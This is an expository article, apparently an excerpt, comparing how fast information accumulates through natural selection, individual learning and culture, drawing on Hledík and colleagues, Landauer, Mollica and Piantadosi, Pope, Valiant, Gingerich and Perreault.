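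Watkins calculated how much Alice could send. Let u be the chance that a given position in the genome mutates in a generation. If the genome is short enough for selection to keep every position right, it can hold at most (ln 2)/u bits, which is about 690 bits when u is one in 1,000. With thorough mixing of genes and a very long genome, the maximum is about 0.11/u², or 115,000 bits. Each position is then only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so it holds only a small fraction of a bit. Without sex, the maximum grows only as log(N)/u, where N is the population size, so an asexual population would have to be impossibly large to match the sexual flies.

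### A ceiling that grows with the population

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, replaced these special cases with a general limit. They compare what would happen if the same population evolved many times with selection and many times without it. The information that selection has added is

D = Σ ψ(u) × log₂[ψ(u) / φ(u)]

In this formula, u is a possible outcome, such as a particular genome. ψ(u) is its probability with selection, φ(u) is its probability without selection, and Σ means adding up over all outcomes. This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its baseline is always evolution by mutation and luck alone, whereas some measures of optimization power leave the choice of default distribution open.

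Suppose a position in the genome has two possible variants, which are equally likely without selection. If selection guarantees the better one, D is 1 bit. If selection makes the better one 75% likely, D is 0.19 bits, and at 55% it is 0.007 bits. A DNA letter has four possibilities, so a letter that selection fully determines holds 2 bits.

Hledík and colleagues calculate D for the make-up of the whole population, for the genome of one randomly chosen member and for any trait of that member. D for the population is always at least as large as D for the genome, which is at least as large as D for the trait, so a limit on the population's D also limits the other two. This answers Worden's complaint that MacKay had no measure of information in observable traits.

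The limit on the increase in D in one generation is

ΔD ≤ k × N × C

N is the number of organisms in the population. If offspring have one parent, k is 1, and if selection acts on both of two parents, k is 2. C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally the members of the population reproduce:

C = Σ x_g × w_g × log₂(w_g)

Here x_g is the fraction of the population with genome g, and w_g is the average number of offspring of its carriers, divided by the average for the whole population. If half the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average, C is 1 bit. If one half has 20% more offspring than average and the other half 20% fewer, C is about 0.03 bits.

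The factor of N arises because, with one parent per offspring, forming the next generation takes N separate draws from the existing population. Without selection, every member would be equally likely to be drawn each time. C is the number of bits by which selection shifts a single draw away from these equal odds, so the total over all N draws is N × C bits. With two parents per offspring, there are 2N draws.

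The early limits on the information gained per generation were about equal to the cost, C, without the factor of N. Suppose one organism in a population of 100 has a useful variant and only that organism breeds, so the variant takes over in a single generation. C is 6.6 bits, and the limit of N × C is 664 bits. But the variant would have taken over by luck 1 time in 100, so the takeover adds only 6.6 bits. Nearly all the selection went into making the variant spread quickly, which adds no information to the final result. Weak selection slightly changes the odds in a long process that is mostly luck, and hardly any of it is wasted. When selection is weakest, a population gains up to N bits for each bit of C.

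One weakly selected position holds very little information, so large gains require many positions. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 positions each, where each good variant added 1% to fitness. Once the population settled, it held 88 bits, or 0.088 bits per position, so each position had the better variant about two-thirds of the time. Maintaining these bits took only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. In similar simulations without mixing of genes, populations maintained less information with the same amount of selection.

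These results also show that Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes would be about right if selection were so strong that it removed each error at once. Every bit of C could then maintain (ln 2)/μ bits, where μ is the mutation rate. With one error per 100 million letters, that is about 70 million bits, or 9 megabytes. When selection is weak, mutation is rare and genes mix freely, the figure is about N/μ, or 10¹² bits for a population N of 10,000. That is far more than the 6 billion bits the human genome could hold, so Hledík and colleagues suggest that genome length or other factors matter more.

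For the speed at which information can accumulate, they give an example with N = 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03:

2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation

In a million generations this makes 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of what the human genome could hold. If the gain could not exceed the cost, as in the early limits, the same amount of selection would add at most 30,000 bits. The example doesn't need extreme selection, since a C of 0.03 corresponds to the 20% differences above. (The paper gives the matching variance in fitness as 0.018, but its own formula makes it 0.042.)

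Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this happened. Some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and selection may have changed direction and undone earlier gains. Their limit also does not account for the shortage of useful mutations or the difficulty of improving parts that depend on each other. Population size matters in their limit, as it does in Nunney's work on conservation. Nunney recommends linking small populations wherever possible, because together they can adapt to a changing environment when they could not do so in isolation.

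### What selection has actually added

Dividing the information the genome holds now by the time available gives a rough estimate of the actual speed, rather than its limit. According to Hledík and colleagues, biologists can detect selection on less than 15% of the human genome, which is at most 450 million letters, or 900 million bits. If all of this had accumulated since the start of the Cambrian, at one generation a year, the average would be below 2 bits per generation. Many weakly selected letters could add to the total without being detectable, but even if selection had determined every letter, the average would be only 12 bits. The human lineage therefore can't have kept up 600 bits per generation for long, because its genome would have been full after 10 million generations.

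This average counts only the bits that remain useful. If selection adds 100 bits and a change of environment makes 99 of them useless, only 1 counts toward the average. Yudkowsky, following the biologist George Williams, thinks that mammals have mostly been replacing old adaptations with new ones, and sees no reason to consider a dog more complex than a dinosaur. If so, the total number of useful bits in the genome has barely changed for a very long time, however quickly selection has been working.

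Hawking's estimate of about one useful bit a year in human DNA comes to 25 bits per generation, assuming 25-year generations. That falls between the limits, at about 90 times Kimura's rate but far below 600 bits. It is one guess at the useful changes in one lineage, so it isn't enough to tell which limit is closer to the truth.

Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014), in *Is information a selectable trait?*, state that nobody can currently measure how information changed along a historical line of descent, because the extinct ancestors' DNA is missing. They used Avida, software for evolving small programs, in which they could track every organism in every generation. To find how much information a program held, they calculated how every possible change to a single instruction would affect the program's fitness. A position where only one of the 26 possible instructions worked held 4.7 bits, and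 a position where any instruction would do held none.

In populations of 400 programs, selection strongly favoured those with more information. It acted only weakly on program length, and not at all on a marker that had no effect. Mirmomeni and colleagues conclude that information must increase if the environment stays the same. It can also fall suddenly when the environment changes. For example, when doctors introduce a new antibiotic, bacteria lose information about their surroundings even though their DNA has not changed.

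### Exports and online videos

The formula for C uses only the competing types, their shares and their growth, so it also applies outside biology. The communication scholar Martin Hilbert has applied the same mathematics to Canadian exports and to views of online videos, with products or videos in place of genomes and growth relative to the average in place of fitness.

An invented country exports 50 billion dollars of oil and 50 billion dollars of timber. The next year it exports 72 billion of oil and 48 billion of timber. Oil's share has risen from 50% to 60%, and the formula gives about 0.03 bits, the same as for the population with 20% differences in offspring. If exports of both had doubled, the shares would not have changed and the formula would give zero. The result would be the same whether the oil producers had found a better method or a distant war had raised the price of oil. Likewise,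 a video can gain share because it is better than the others or because a website recommends it more often.

If oil's share falls back to 50% in the third year, the formula gives another 0.03 bits. The yearly figures then add up to 0.06 bits, even though the shares are back where they began. Hledík and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the sum of the per-generation figures as an upper limit and measuring the information separately, by comparison with what would have happened without selection. To do the same for exports, an economist would need to know how the shares would have moved by chance alone.

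## How much individuals learn and how much culture keeps

Selection stores its results in DNA, which offspring inherit, but what a person learns is stored in the brain and isn't inherited. To compare the two in bits, we need to know how much a person learns and how much of it reaches the next generation. Estimates of how much a person learns differ enormously because some researchers count the information that reaches the senses, some count what affects behaviour, and others count what stays in memory.

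### Sensing and acting

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. One of its examples is a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. A keyboard with 32 keys would allow 5 bits per character, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. Meister explained the result to The Transmitter in terms of the number of different strings of letters the typist could produce in the next second, which is about 1,000, or roughly 2¹⁰.

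Memory contests give similar rates without any typing. In blindfolded speedcubing, contestants study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits per second. A champion who memorized a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 226 bits, or 18 per second. Another champion memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 5 bits per second.

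Zheng and Meister's table also has higher rates, such as 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech. Part of the spread comes from what people count. Speech carries about 39 bits per second if we count sounds but only about 13 if we count words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). The rate also depends on the task, because it measures how much uncertainty a person removes about the task's outcome (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, 2026). Hitting a key harder adds no bits in typing, where the letter stays the same, but it can add some in piano playing, where it changes the sound.

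The senses take in far more. Zheng and Meister estimate that each light-detecting cone cell in the eye can transmit 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The nerve from the eye to the brain carries at most about 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a lower estimate of about 10 million for a human eye, scaled up from recordings from guinea pigs. By any of these figures, people act on at most about a millionth of what they sense.

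The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit of 10 bits per second applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Someone who trips and recovers makes many rapid corrections without choosing any of them. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting such signals would give a far higher rate, but found the argument for the limit convincing for conscious tasks.

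Unconscious processing might also store information that people cannot report. Zheng and Meister respond with an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only roughly vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Ordinary scenes contain lines at every angle across 180 degrees, but the kittens saw a range of only about 40. Learning this narrower range perfectly provides log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This argument applies to general facts about scenes, which are the same everywhere in the field of view, but not to skills such as knapping flint or plaiting sinew, which require the hands to learn many separate adjustments.

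### Remembering

Early estimates of human memory were based on the brain's physical workings. John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, counted all the nerve impulses in a lifetime and arrived at 10²⁰ bits. Zheng and Meister multiply about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons by 5 bits each, which gives 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. They consider this a vast overestimate because it treats every combination of connection strengths as a workable brain. They also calculate that a person who took in 10 bits per second for 100 years, without sleeping or forgetting anything, would acquire only about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits.

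Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory*, describes how the psychologist Thomas Landauer measured how much people remember. Landauer reanalysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and then answered questions after a delay of minutes to days. Many of the questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so even a vague memory could help. Often a second group took the same test without having seen the material, and the difference between the groups' scores showed how much the first group had remembered. Landauer converted the amount remembered into bits and divided by the study time. The result was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material, which over a lifetime comes to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits.

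One of Landauer's conversions treats each picture as if the brain filed it under a random code. Suppose you study 1,000 pictures and later mistake about 12% of new pictures for ones you have seen. If the codes were 13 bits long, there would be 8,192 possible codes and your 1,000 pictures would occupy about 12% of them, so a new picture would match a used code about that often. Your memory therefore behaves as though it stored about 13 bits per picture. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that Landauer's estimates were 10 to 14 bits per item, and that estimates from later experiments with adults and with young children also fell in this range.

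Landauer's estimate of 10⁹ bits is good to about a factor of ten, according to Merkle, who adds that Landauer didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle. After a 1988 critique by Hunter, Landauer replied that he had estimated how much people remember, not their underlying capacities.

### Learning a language

Mollica and Piantadosi avoided memory tests altogether. They asked how many possibilities a child has to rule out in order to know English, and added up the answers for five kinds of knowledge:

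| Kind of knowledge | Best guess in bits | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 50 sounds at 15 bits each |
| Forms of words | 400,000 | 40,000 words at 10 bits each |
| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 | 40,000 words at 300 bits each |
| Frequency of words | 80,000 | 40,000 words at 2 bits each |
| Grammar | 697 | the structure of 111 varied sentences |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, with a plausible range of 0.8 million to 40 million. Over 18 years, the best guess averages about 1,900 bits a day.

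The grammar figure is small because most sentences are short. A sentence of 11 words can be divided into nested pairs of phrases in 16,796 ways, so identifying the right one takes 14 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the constructions of English. Speakers can apply the same constructions to new sentences without learning anything more.

Nearly all of the total depends on word meanings, which are the hardest part to measure. Mollica and Piantadosi treat meanings as regions in a space of about 300 dimensions. A child who doesn't know the word "accordion" has no idea where in the space it lies, while an adult can place it among a few similar instruments. They compared distances between near and distant words in a large database and estimated that learning a word halves the range of possibilities once along each dimension. (They calculate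 this as half the logarithm of the ratio between the distances. If the distances are standard deviations, as they say, it should be the whole logarithm, which would double the total to about 24 million bits, still within their range.)

Their lower bound uses a different baseline, in which children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to match each one to its word. There are 40,000! possible matchings, so picking the right one takes about 554,000 bits. The adult knows the same amount of English in both cases, but the lower bound assumes that genes supply most of that knowledge.

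All these estimates count bits, but bits of memory need not be useful. The card champion's 226 bits are worthless once the contest is over, while knowing which of two similar berries is poisonous is worth 1 bit and may save a life. No one has an estimate of the useful share of everything a person remembers. The language figure comes closest, because it covers only what someone needs in order to speak and understand English. If we spread it evenly over 18 years, the rates compare as follows:

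| What we count | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sensed | up to about 1,000,000,000 | Zheng and Meister |
| Acted on | about 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Remembered for minutes to days | about 2 | Landauer, in Merkle |
| Learned about a native language | about 0.02 | Mollica and Piantadosi |

### Learning that outlives the learner

Even a billion bits per lifetime add nothing to a species' knowledge if each generation starts again. In a simple model, each generation discovers a bits for itself and passes on a fraction r of everything it knows. Knowledge grows until discoveries only replace what is lost, at

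K = a / (1 − r)

If each generation discovers 1,000 bits and passes on nothing, the stock of knowledge stays at 1,000 bits. If each generation passes on 90% of its stock, the stock levels off at 10,000 bits, and at 99% it levels off at 100,000. Reducing losses from 10% to 1% therefore raises the final stock as much as making ten times as many discoveries.

Most animals are close to the case where r is zero, but Xie and Alanwar note that songbirds, parrots, whales and several other groups learn sounds from one another. Humans pass on far more, but only through speech, gestures and objects that another person can see or hear. *Living Together* (2017) estimates that the brain performs perhaps 10¹⁸ calculations per second, while human communication carries about 100 bits per second, a ratio of 10¹⁶. Because calculations aren't bits, the ratio doesn't measure the share of a person's knowledge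 that others receive. Even 100 bits per second is high compared with the 13 that speech carries when we count words.

Learners also keep little of what they hear. Xie and Alanwar report that a 20-year-old has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words. At the typist's rate of 5 bits per word, this comes to between 150 million and 2 billion bits, from which the learner has extracted about 12.5 million bits of English. The rest may have taught the learner about other things, but it didn't add to their knowledge of the language.

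Learners don't copy a language exactly, either. When researchers asked 100 people about common nouns such as "penguin", they found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for each noun, and the speakers assumed that everyone shared their own. A community can therefore pass on a word almost perfectly but its meaning only roughly. Meanings make up most of the 12.5 million bits, so that total overstates how much any two speakers have in common.

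Passing knowledge on can also improve it. In laboratory experiments, researchers teach a person an invented language, use that person's answers to teach the next, and so on. The language becomes more regular and easier to learn, though nobody sets out to improve it. A similar thing happened when a school for deaf children in Nicaragua expanded. The pupils had been using separate gesture systems from home, and within two cohorts they had combined these into a language with hierarchical grammar. Children who joined young made most of the innovations.

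Without specialists or writing, a community can know only about as much as one person can learn. Specialists raise that limit. Xie and Alanwar cite the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech but still uses both words correctly because other people know the difference. Writing raises the limit further, since a book can preserve knowledge that no living person has. Readers still have to learn to read and spend time on each book, so a library can grow without limit, but each person can then read only a smaller share of it.

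### Pope's factor of 100,000

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope used the learning that remains after the learner dies to estimate how much faster culture is than biological evolution. Pope argues more broadly that AI development will not repeat the sudden jump that culture gave humanity.

Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

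2 updates × 31.5 million seconds × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion updates

If culture permanently keeps one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it gains about 126,000 updates per generation, while biological evolution gets one round of selection. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster.

This ratio of steps is a ratio of speeds only if a brain update and a generation of selection add equal amounts of information. Pope thinks a brain update probably adds more, which would make the figure an underestimate. But a single generation of selection acts on every member of the population and on many genes at once, while a brain update might be only a slight adjustment. The rate of two updates per second is also an assumption.

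Landauer's figure lets us do the same calculation in bits. A lifetime's memory is about 10⁹ bits, of which Pope's one part in 10,000 is 100,000 bits. Kimura's rate for selection was 0.29 bits per generation, and the limit of Hledík and colleagues allowed 600 in their example. Culture is then faster by a factor of

100,000 / 0.29 ≈ 340,000

or

100,000 / 600 ≈ 170

The two answers differ by a factor of about 2,000, entirely because they use different rates for selection. Pope's answer lies between them because, at 2 bits per second, each of his updates happens to equal 1 bit, so his ratio is what we would get if selection added exactly 1 bit per generation.

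Another problem is that Pope's 1.26 billion updates belong to one brain, while the share that culture keeps is a share of what the whole generation learns. The two rates for selection also apply to a whole population. A population of 10,000, the size in Hledík and colleagues' example, would have 10,000 brains learning at once. If no two people learned the same thing, culture would keep 10,000 times as much:

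| Rate of selection | Culture's lead, counting one person's learning | Culture's lead, if 10,000 people learn entirely different things |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 bits per generation | 340,000 | 3.4 billion |
| 600 bits per generation | 170 | 1.7 million |

The right figure depends on how much people's learning overlaps. Two children who learn English acquire 12.5 million bits each, but the second child adds almost nothing to what the community knows. Most learning in most societies has probably repeated what others already knew.

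For the same reason, it matters whether culture keeps old knowledge or adds to it. Each generation has to relearn 12.5 million bits just to keep its language, which is 125 times the 100,000 bits in the calculation above, but this relearning doesn't advance culture. The speed of cultural change depends on how many new, lasting bits each generation adds, and Pope's one part in 10,000 is a guess at that number.

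If selection ran at the higher rate, a population would have to add 600 bits of new and lasting knowledge in each generation for its culture to keep pace. At the typist's rate of 1 bit per character, that is about 120 words of English, or one paragraph. A modern country easily adds that much, but it is less obvious that a small band of foragers did when its tools hardly changed for thousands of years. If selection ran at the lower rate of 0.29 bits per generation, one lasting yes-or-no discovery every three generations would be enough.

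### Counting trials instead of bits

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant compared evolution with learning in a way that avoids assigning bits to a brain update. *Evolvability* (2009) treats natural selection as a restricted form of machine learning and asks how many trials it needs. In Valiant's model, an organism has a rule for responding to its surroundings, such as which proteins to make at which temperature, and there is an ideal rule that would always give the best response. The organism's performance is

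Perf = Σ D(x) × f(x) × r(x)

Here x is a situation, D(x) is how often it occurs, f(x) is the ideal response and r(x) is the organism's response. Each response is +1 or −1. An organism that always responds correctly scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0. In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants of the current rule. Selection favours a variant that scores noticeably better or, if there is none, one that scores about the same.

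Valiant calls a type of rule evolvable if this process reliably gets close to the ideal without needing an impractical number of generations, organisms or experiences. The number of trials is impractical if doubling the number of conditions in the environment squares it, but the rule may be evolvable if doubling the conditions only multiplies the trials by a fixed factor, such as eight.

Selection acts only on an organism's overall score, whereas a learner can use each experience separately. For example, suppose a panel has 20 switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of the switches in a hidden set are on. The learner has to find out which switches are in the set. There are 2²⁰ possible sets, about a million, so the answer contains 20 bits. Observing the lamp at a new setting of the panel typically rules out half of the remaining sets, so the learner needs only a little over 20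 observations.

Selection gets no such help, because an organism whose rule uses the wrong set of switches predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time, even if the set is wrong by only one switch. Every wrong rule therefore scores 0, and a mutation that only brings the organism closer to the right set gives no advantage. The population has to find the right set among a million by luck. Valiant proved that rules of this kind are not evolvable, although a learner can find them quickly.

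Selection works better on other rules. Suppose the ideal is to respond only when several particular conditions are all present. An organism that checks for most of them can do better than one that checks for few, so selection can build on partial successes. Valiant proved that such rules are evolvable if every combination of conditions is equally common.

In this model, a learner can efficiently find anything that selection can, and some things that selection can't. This supports the common ranking of learning above natural selection without treating a step of one as equal to a step of the other. It doesn't give a ratio to compare with Pope's, because the proofs concern how the number of trials grows with the size of the problem, not how long a trial takes. The learner in the proofs is also ideal. Few people could work out the lamp's rule from 20 observations in their heads. With pencil and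 paper, people could treat each observation as an equation and solve for the switches, but they would almost certainly have learned that method from someone else.

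## Rates of change in traits, from finch beaks to arrowheads

We can still measure the length of an extinct horse's bones or a prehistoric arrowhead, although we can no longer count the bits of information that selection added to the horse or the trials that led to the arrowhead. Biologists have recorded the sizes of beaks, teeth and bones, and archaeologists have recorded the sizes of arrowheads, pots and houses. These records are large enough to compare rates of biological and cultural change.

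### Darwins and haldanes

J. B. S. Haldane proposed a unit for such comparisons in 1949, some years before he worked out the cost of selection, and suggested calling it the darwin. One darwin is a change by a factor of e per million years:

rate in darwins = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes of the trait at the start and the end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. The logarithms make this a measure of proportional change, so a shrew species and a whale species that both evolve to be 10% larger in the same time have the same rate. Haldane estimated that horses had evolved at about 0.04 darwins, or 4% per million years.

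In the invented village, jars grew from 20 to 26 centimetres in 25 years. Dividing ln 26 − ln 20, or 0.262, by 0.000025 million years gives a rate of about 10,500 darwins. This is an average over the 25 years, in a unit meant for fossils.

Haldane himself thought the generation a more suitable unit of time if evolution depends on selection. He also saw a case for measuring change against the variation within a population, since that variation is what selection has to work with. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich later combined the two ideas in a unit he called the haldane, which is a change of one standard deviation per generation:

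rate in haldanes = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / (s × g)

Here s is the standard deviation of the logarithms of individual sizes, and g is the number of generations. Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, compares his own generation with his students, who are about a centimetre taller. The average logarithm of height rose from 5.140 to 5.145 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the rate is 0.005/0.05, or 0.1 haldanes. If a generation is 25 years, the same change is 200 darwins, or 5,000 times the rate for horses.

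Selection could have caused this increase in height. If half the variation in height is inherited, parents would have needed to average only about 1.7 centimetres taller than their generation as a whole. But better food could also explain the change, and Gingerich does not claim to know which it was. A rate in either unit measures how fast a trait changed but does not identify the cause.

A rate in darwins depends on whether size is measured as length or volume, a defect that haldanes avoid. Doubling an animal's length without changing its shape multiplies its volume by eight, and ln 8 is three times ln 2, so the same growth gives three times as many darwins when measured by volume. If the village's jars kept their shape, their height changed at 10,500 darwins and their capacity at 31,500. In haldanes the two rates are equal, because the standard deviation of log capacity is also three times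 that of log height.

Haldanes, which measure change in standard deviations per generation, suit living animals better than artefacts. Archaeologists often don't report standard deviations, and a generation of pots has no known length. The standard deviation also shrinks when makers become more consistent, so the same change in size gives a higher rate. A 1% increase in height is a tenth of a standard deviation for hand-made jars that vary by about 10%, but ten standard deviations for factory jars that vary by 0.1%.

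### Why short intervals give high rates

Gingerich pointed out in 1983 that the longer the interval between two measurements, the lower the rate, which affects every comparison of this kind. The rate falls partly because changes reverse. A beak that grows for ten years and shrinks for the next ten has changed quickly in each decade but hardly at all over the twenty years.

Gingerich's 2001 paper separates three cases, in all of which a trait moves by 0.1 standard deviations every generation. It may always move in the same direction, move up or down at random, or alternate between up and down. The average rate, in standard deviations per generation, depends on the interval as follows:

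| Movement | Over 1 generation | Over 100 | Over 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same way | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| At random | 0.1 | about 0.01 | about 0.001 |
| Up, then down | 0.1 | at most 0.001 | at most 0.00001 |

On a plot of the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the interval, steady change in one direction gives a straight line with a slope of 0, a random walk gives about −0.5, and stasis gives −1. Gingerich compared these slopes with those from an experiment in which Falconer bred mice for 23 generations. Lines bred for large size gave a slope of −0.24, fairly close to the value for steady change. Unselected control lines gave −0.84. Wild and fossil populations gave slopes of about −1.

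A slope of −1 means the total change is about the same however long the interval. In Gingerich's survey, fossil rates ran from about 0.01 haldanes over 100 generations to about 0.000001 over a million, so the total change in both cases is roughly one standard deviation.

Gingerich attributes this to limits on how far traits can change. One of the smallest living mammals, a shrew, weighs about 3 grams and the largest, a whale, weighs about 100 tonnes, but their sizes are only about 100 standard deviations apart. At 0.1 standard deviations per generation, a random walk starting from a middling size would cover the whole range in about 65,000 generations. Mammals have had about ten million generations since their modern groups appeared, so for over 99% of that time their sizes could only vary within a range already covered.

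The remaining reason is arithmetic. Stephen Jay Gould called the curve "a psychological and mathematical artifact" in the title of his 1984 reply to Gingerich. Time is the denominator of every rate, so rates fall as time increases even if the amount of change is unrelated to time. The psychological part is the choice of comparisons. Over short periods, researchers pick cases where they expect a detectable change, and over long periods they pick only animals that are still similar enough to compare. Both habits keep the amounts of change within a narrow range.

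### Measurement noise and the replies

In *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time*, O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024) argue that measurement error produces much of the pattern Gingerich found, in which rates fall as the time interval grows. Suppose a bird's average beak length never changes, but two estimates of it typically differ by 1% because of sampling and imprecise rulers. Estimates made a year apart give a rate of 10,000 darwins, estimates 1,000 years apart give 10, and estimates a million years apart give 0.01.

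To see how much of the pattern arises this way, they fitted the equation

rate = h/t + m × t + b

to five sets of published rates, covering DNA, body size, the formation of species and extinction. The time interval is t, and the term h/t is what a constant amount of error would contribute. In every set this term was positive and supplied much of the rate over short intervals. Over long intervals, where real change has had time to outgrow the error, the other terms mattered more.

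They also shuffled the data. In a set of 5,886 rates of change in body size, they gave each interval an amount of change taken at random from elsewhere in the set. A water flea measured over one summer could be assigned the size difference between two dinosaurs that lived 98 million years apart. An equation fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in rates, while equations fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6% on average. The DNA data were an exception, with the shuffled versions doing substantially worse.

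The shuffling shows that the amount of body-size change has little to do with elapsed time, but it doesn't show that noise is the reason, because a trait that really fluctuates between fixed limits would give the same result. How much of the change noise could explain depends on the number of specimens. Two skeletons taken at random from an unchanging population differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, which is about the size of the typical fossil change in Gingerich's survey. With 25 skeletons at each date, the averages would differ by only about 0.2 standard deviations, much too little for sampling error to explain a typical change.

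A reply came from De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, who regard noise as one contributor to something more general. They show that, on logarithmic scales,

slope of rate against time = slope of change against time − 1

A measured rate of trait change can rise with the interval only if doubling the interval more than doubles the change, which few evolutionary models predict for long. In simulations without measurement error, random drift at a constant rate produced a slope of −0.5 on a plot of log rate against log interval, and selection holding a trait near a fixed optimum could produce a slope of −1.

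De Lisle and Svensson found a falling curve of rate against time even in 302 records of change within a single generation, mostly in harvested fish. The curve's slope of −0.83 was statistically indistinguishable from −1. These changes cannot be evolution from one generation to the next, because they happen when fishing removes the largest fish or when the survivors grow differently. They recommend plotting the amount of change against time instead of the rate.

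*Three modes of evolution* (Hansen 2024) treats the slopes as more meaningful. It argues that evolutionary changes are as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand, and that on longer scales traits start to follow a random walk. De Lisle and Svensson tested this idea on vertebrate body size. The three modes should have slopes near 0, −1 and −0.5, but the slopes in the data were −0.72, −1.19 and −0.23, and a line with seven bends fitted much better than one with two.

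Harmon, Pennell and colleagues (2021), in *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*, report that rates of DNA change and species formation, like those of trait change, are lower when measured over longer periods. The explanations may differ. When Reijenga and Close (2025), in *Apparent timescaling of fossil diversification rates is caused by sampling bias*, corrected for gaps in the fossil record, the pattern disappeared from fossil diversification rates. For DNA, *Variability and scale-dependence in molecular evolution rate impacts interpretation of eukaryotic evolutionary histories* compares evolution to sediment, which settles in bursts, so that a long average includes the quiet periods between them. On that view, the high short-term rates are real but do not last.

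Whichever explanation is right, a rate means little without the interval over which it was measured. The invented jars, measured over 25 years, changed about 260,000 times as fast as Haldane's horses, whose rates he calculated over 5 to 14 million years. Most of the difference in rates comes from the difference in intervals.

### Perreault's comparison

The anthropologist Charles Perreault took this into account when he compared the two processes in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012). He collected 573 rates of change in artefacts and 503 in animals, all in darwins. The animal rates came from living and fossil populations, excluding laboratory studies and populations that people had disturbed. The cultural rates cover 32 kinds of measurement, 27 of them from North America, including the length of arrowheads, the thickness of cooking pots and window glass, the depth of pit houses and the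 height of printers' type. For artefacts, Perreault used only dimensions such as length, width and thickness, which avoids the problem with volumes.

Without any correction, the artefacts averaged 4,709 darwins and the animals 3,187. The highest rate, 614,969 darwins, was for iron and steel arrowheads from Saskatchewan and was about twice the highest rate for an animal.

Perreault then fitted a line to each group, with the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the interval. He used a mixed model, which lets each series of measurements sit above or below the general line, so that a study contributing 77 rates doesn't count as 77 separate pieces of evidence. The slope was −0.60 for artefacts and −0.79 for animals. Since the lines have different slopes, the gap between them depends on where one looks:

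| Time between measurements | Animal bodies, in darwins | Technologies, in darwins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About six weeks | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1 |
| One year | 14,707 | 21,989 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 61 | 349 | 5.7 |

In a typical year an animal's measurement changes by about 1.4% and an artefact's by about 2.2%. In 1,000 years the figures are 6% and 42%. From the coefficients of the two lines, the ratio for an interval of T years comes to about

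ratio = 1.5 × T^0.194

which gives 3.7 for a century and about 9 for 10,000 years. So the question of how many times faster technology changes than animal bodies has no single answer, even within one data set and in one unit. It also depends on which animals one counts. When Perreault left out the fossils, the coefficients changed, and they imply a ratio of about 1.1 over one year and 7.7 over 1,000.

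Dividing by time cannot explain why the two lines diverge, because it lowers both slopes by 1. In terms of total change, the slopes are 0.40 for artefacts and 0.21 for animals. Artefacts therefore seem to drift further from where they started, while animal bodies more often return. Measurement error could still explain part of the divergence. The lines meet at a change of 1% in six weeks, which is small enough to be error in both groups. If the errors are larger relative to real change in animals, they would make animal rates fall more steeply with time. Perreault also raises the possibility that some short-term changes in animals are direct responses to food or climate that are not passed on genetically.

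Perreault also gives reasons why the archaeological record may miss the fastest cultural changes. When pots in a region suddenly look different, archaeologists often can't tell whether the potters changed their methods or other people moved in. Perreault included only populations that seemed to have stayed in the same place, so he probably left out some cases where the same people suddenly changed their methods. This is less of a problem with fossils, because a species whose teeth have changed rapidly may still be recognizable by its other bones.

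Rates of change in the artefacts were lower for older periods, by about 44% for each tenfold increase in age, which fits the common impression that culture keeps speeding up. But measurements from older periods are usually further apart in time, which by itself lowers the rates. Perreault concludes that this explains at least part of the apparent acceleration.

His final comparison measures change per generation instead of per million years. He took a human generation to be 20 years and excluded the fossils because their generation times are uncertain. Technologies then changed faster than animals over every interval, even those shorter than 20 years. Most of this result comes from the change of units. For an animal that breeds once a year, counting in generations multiplies the ratio of technological to biological rates over one-year intervals by 20, from 1.5 to 30.

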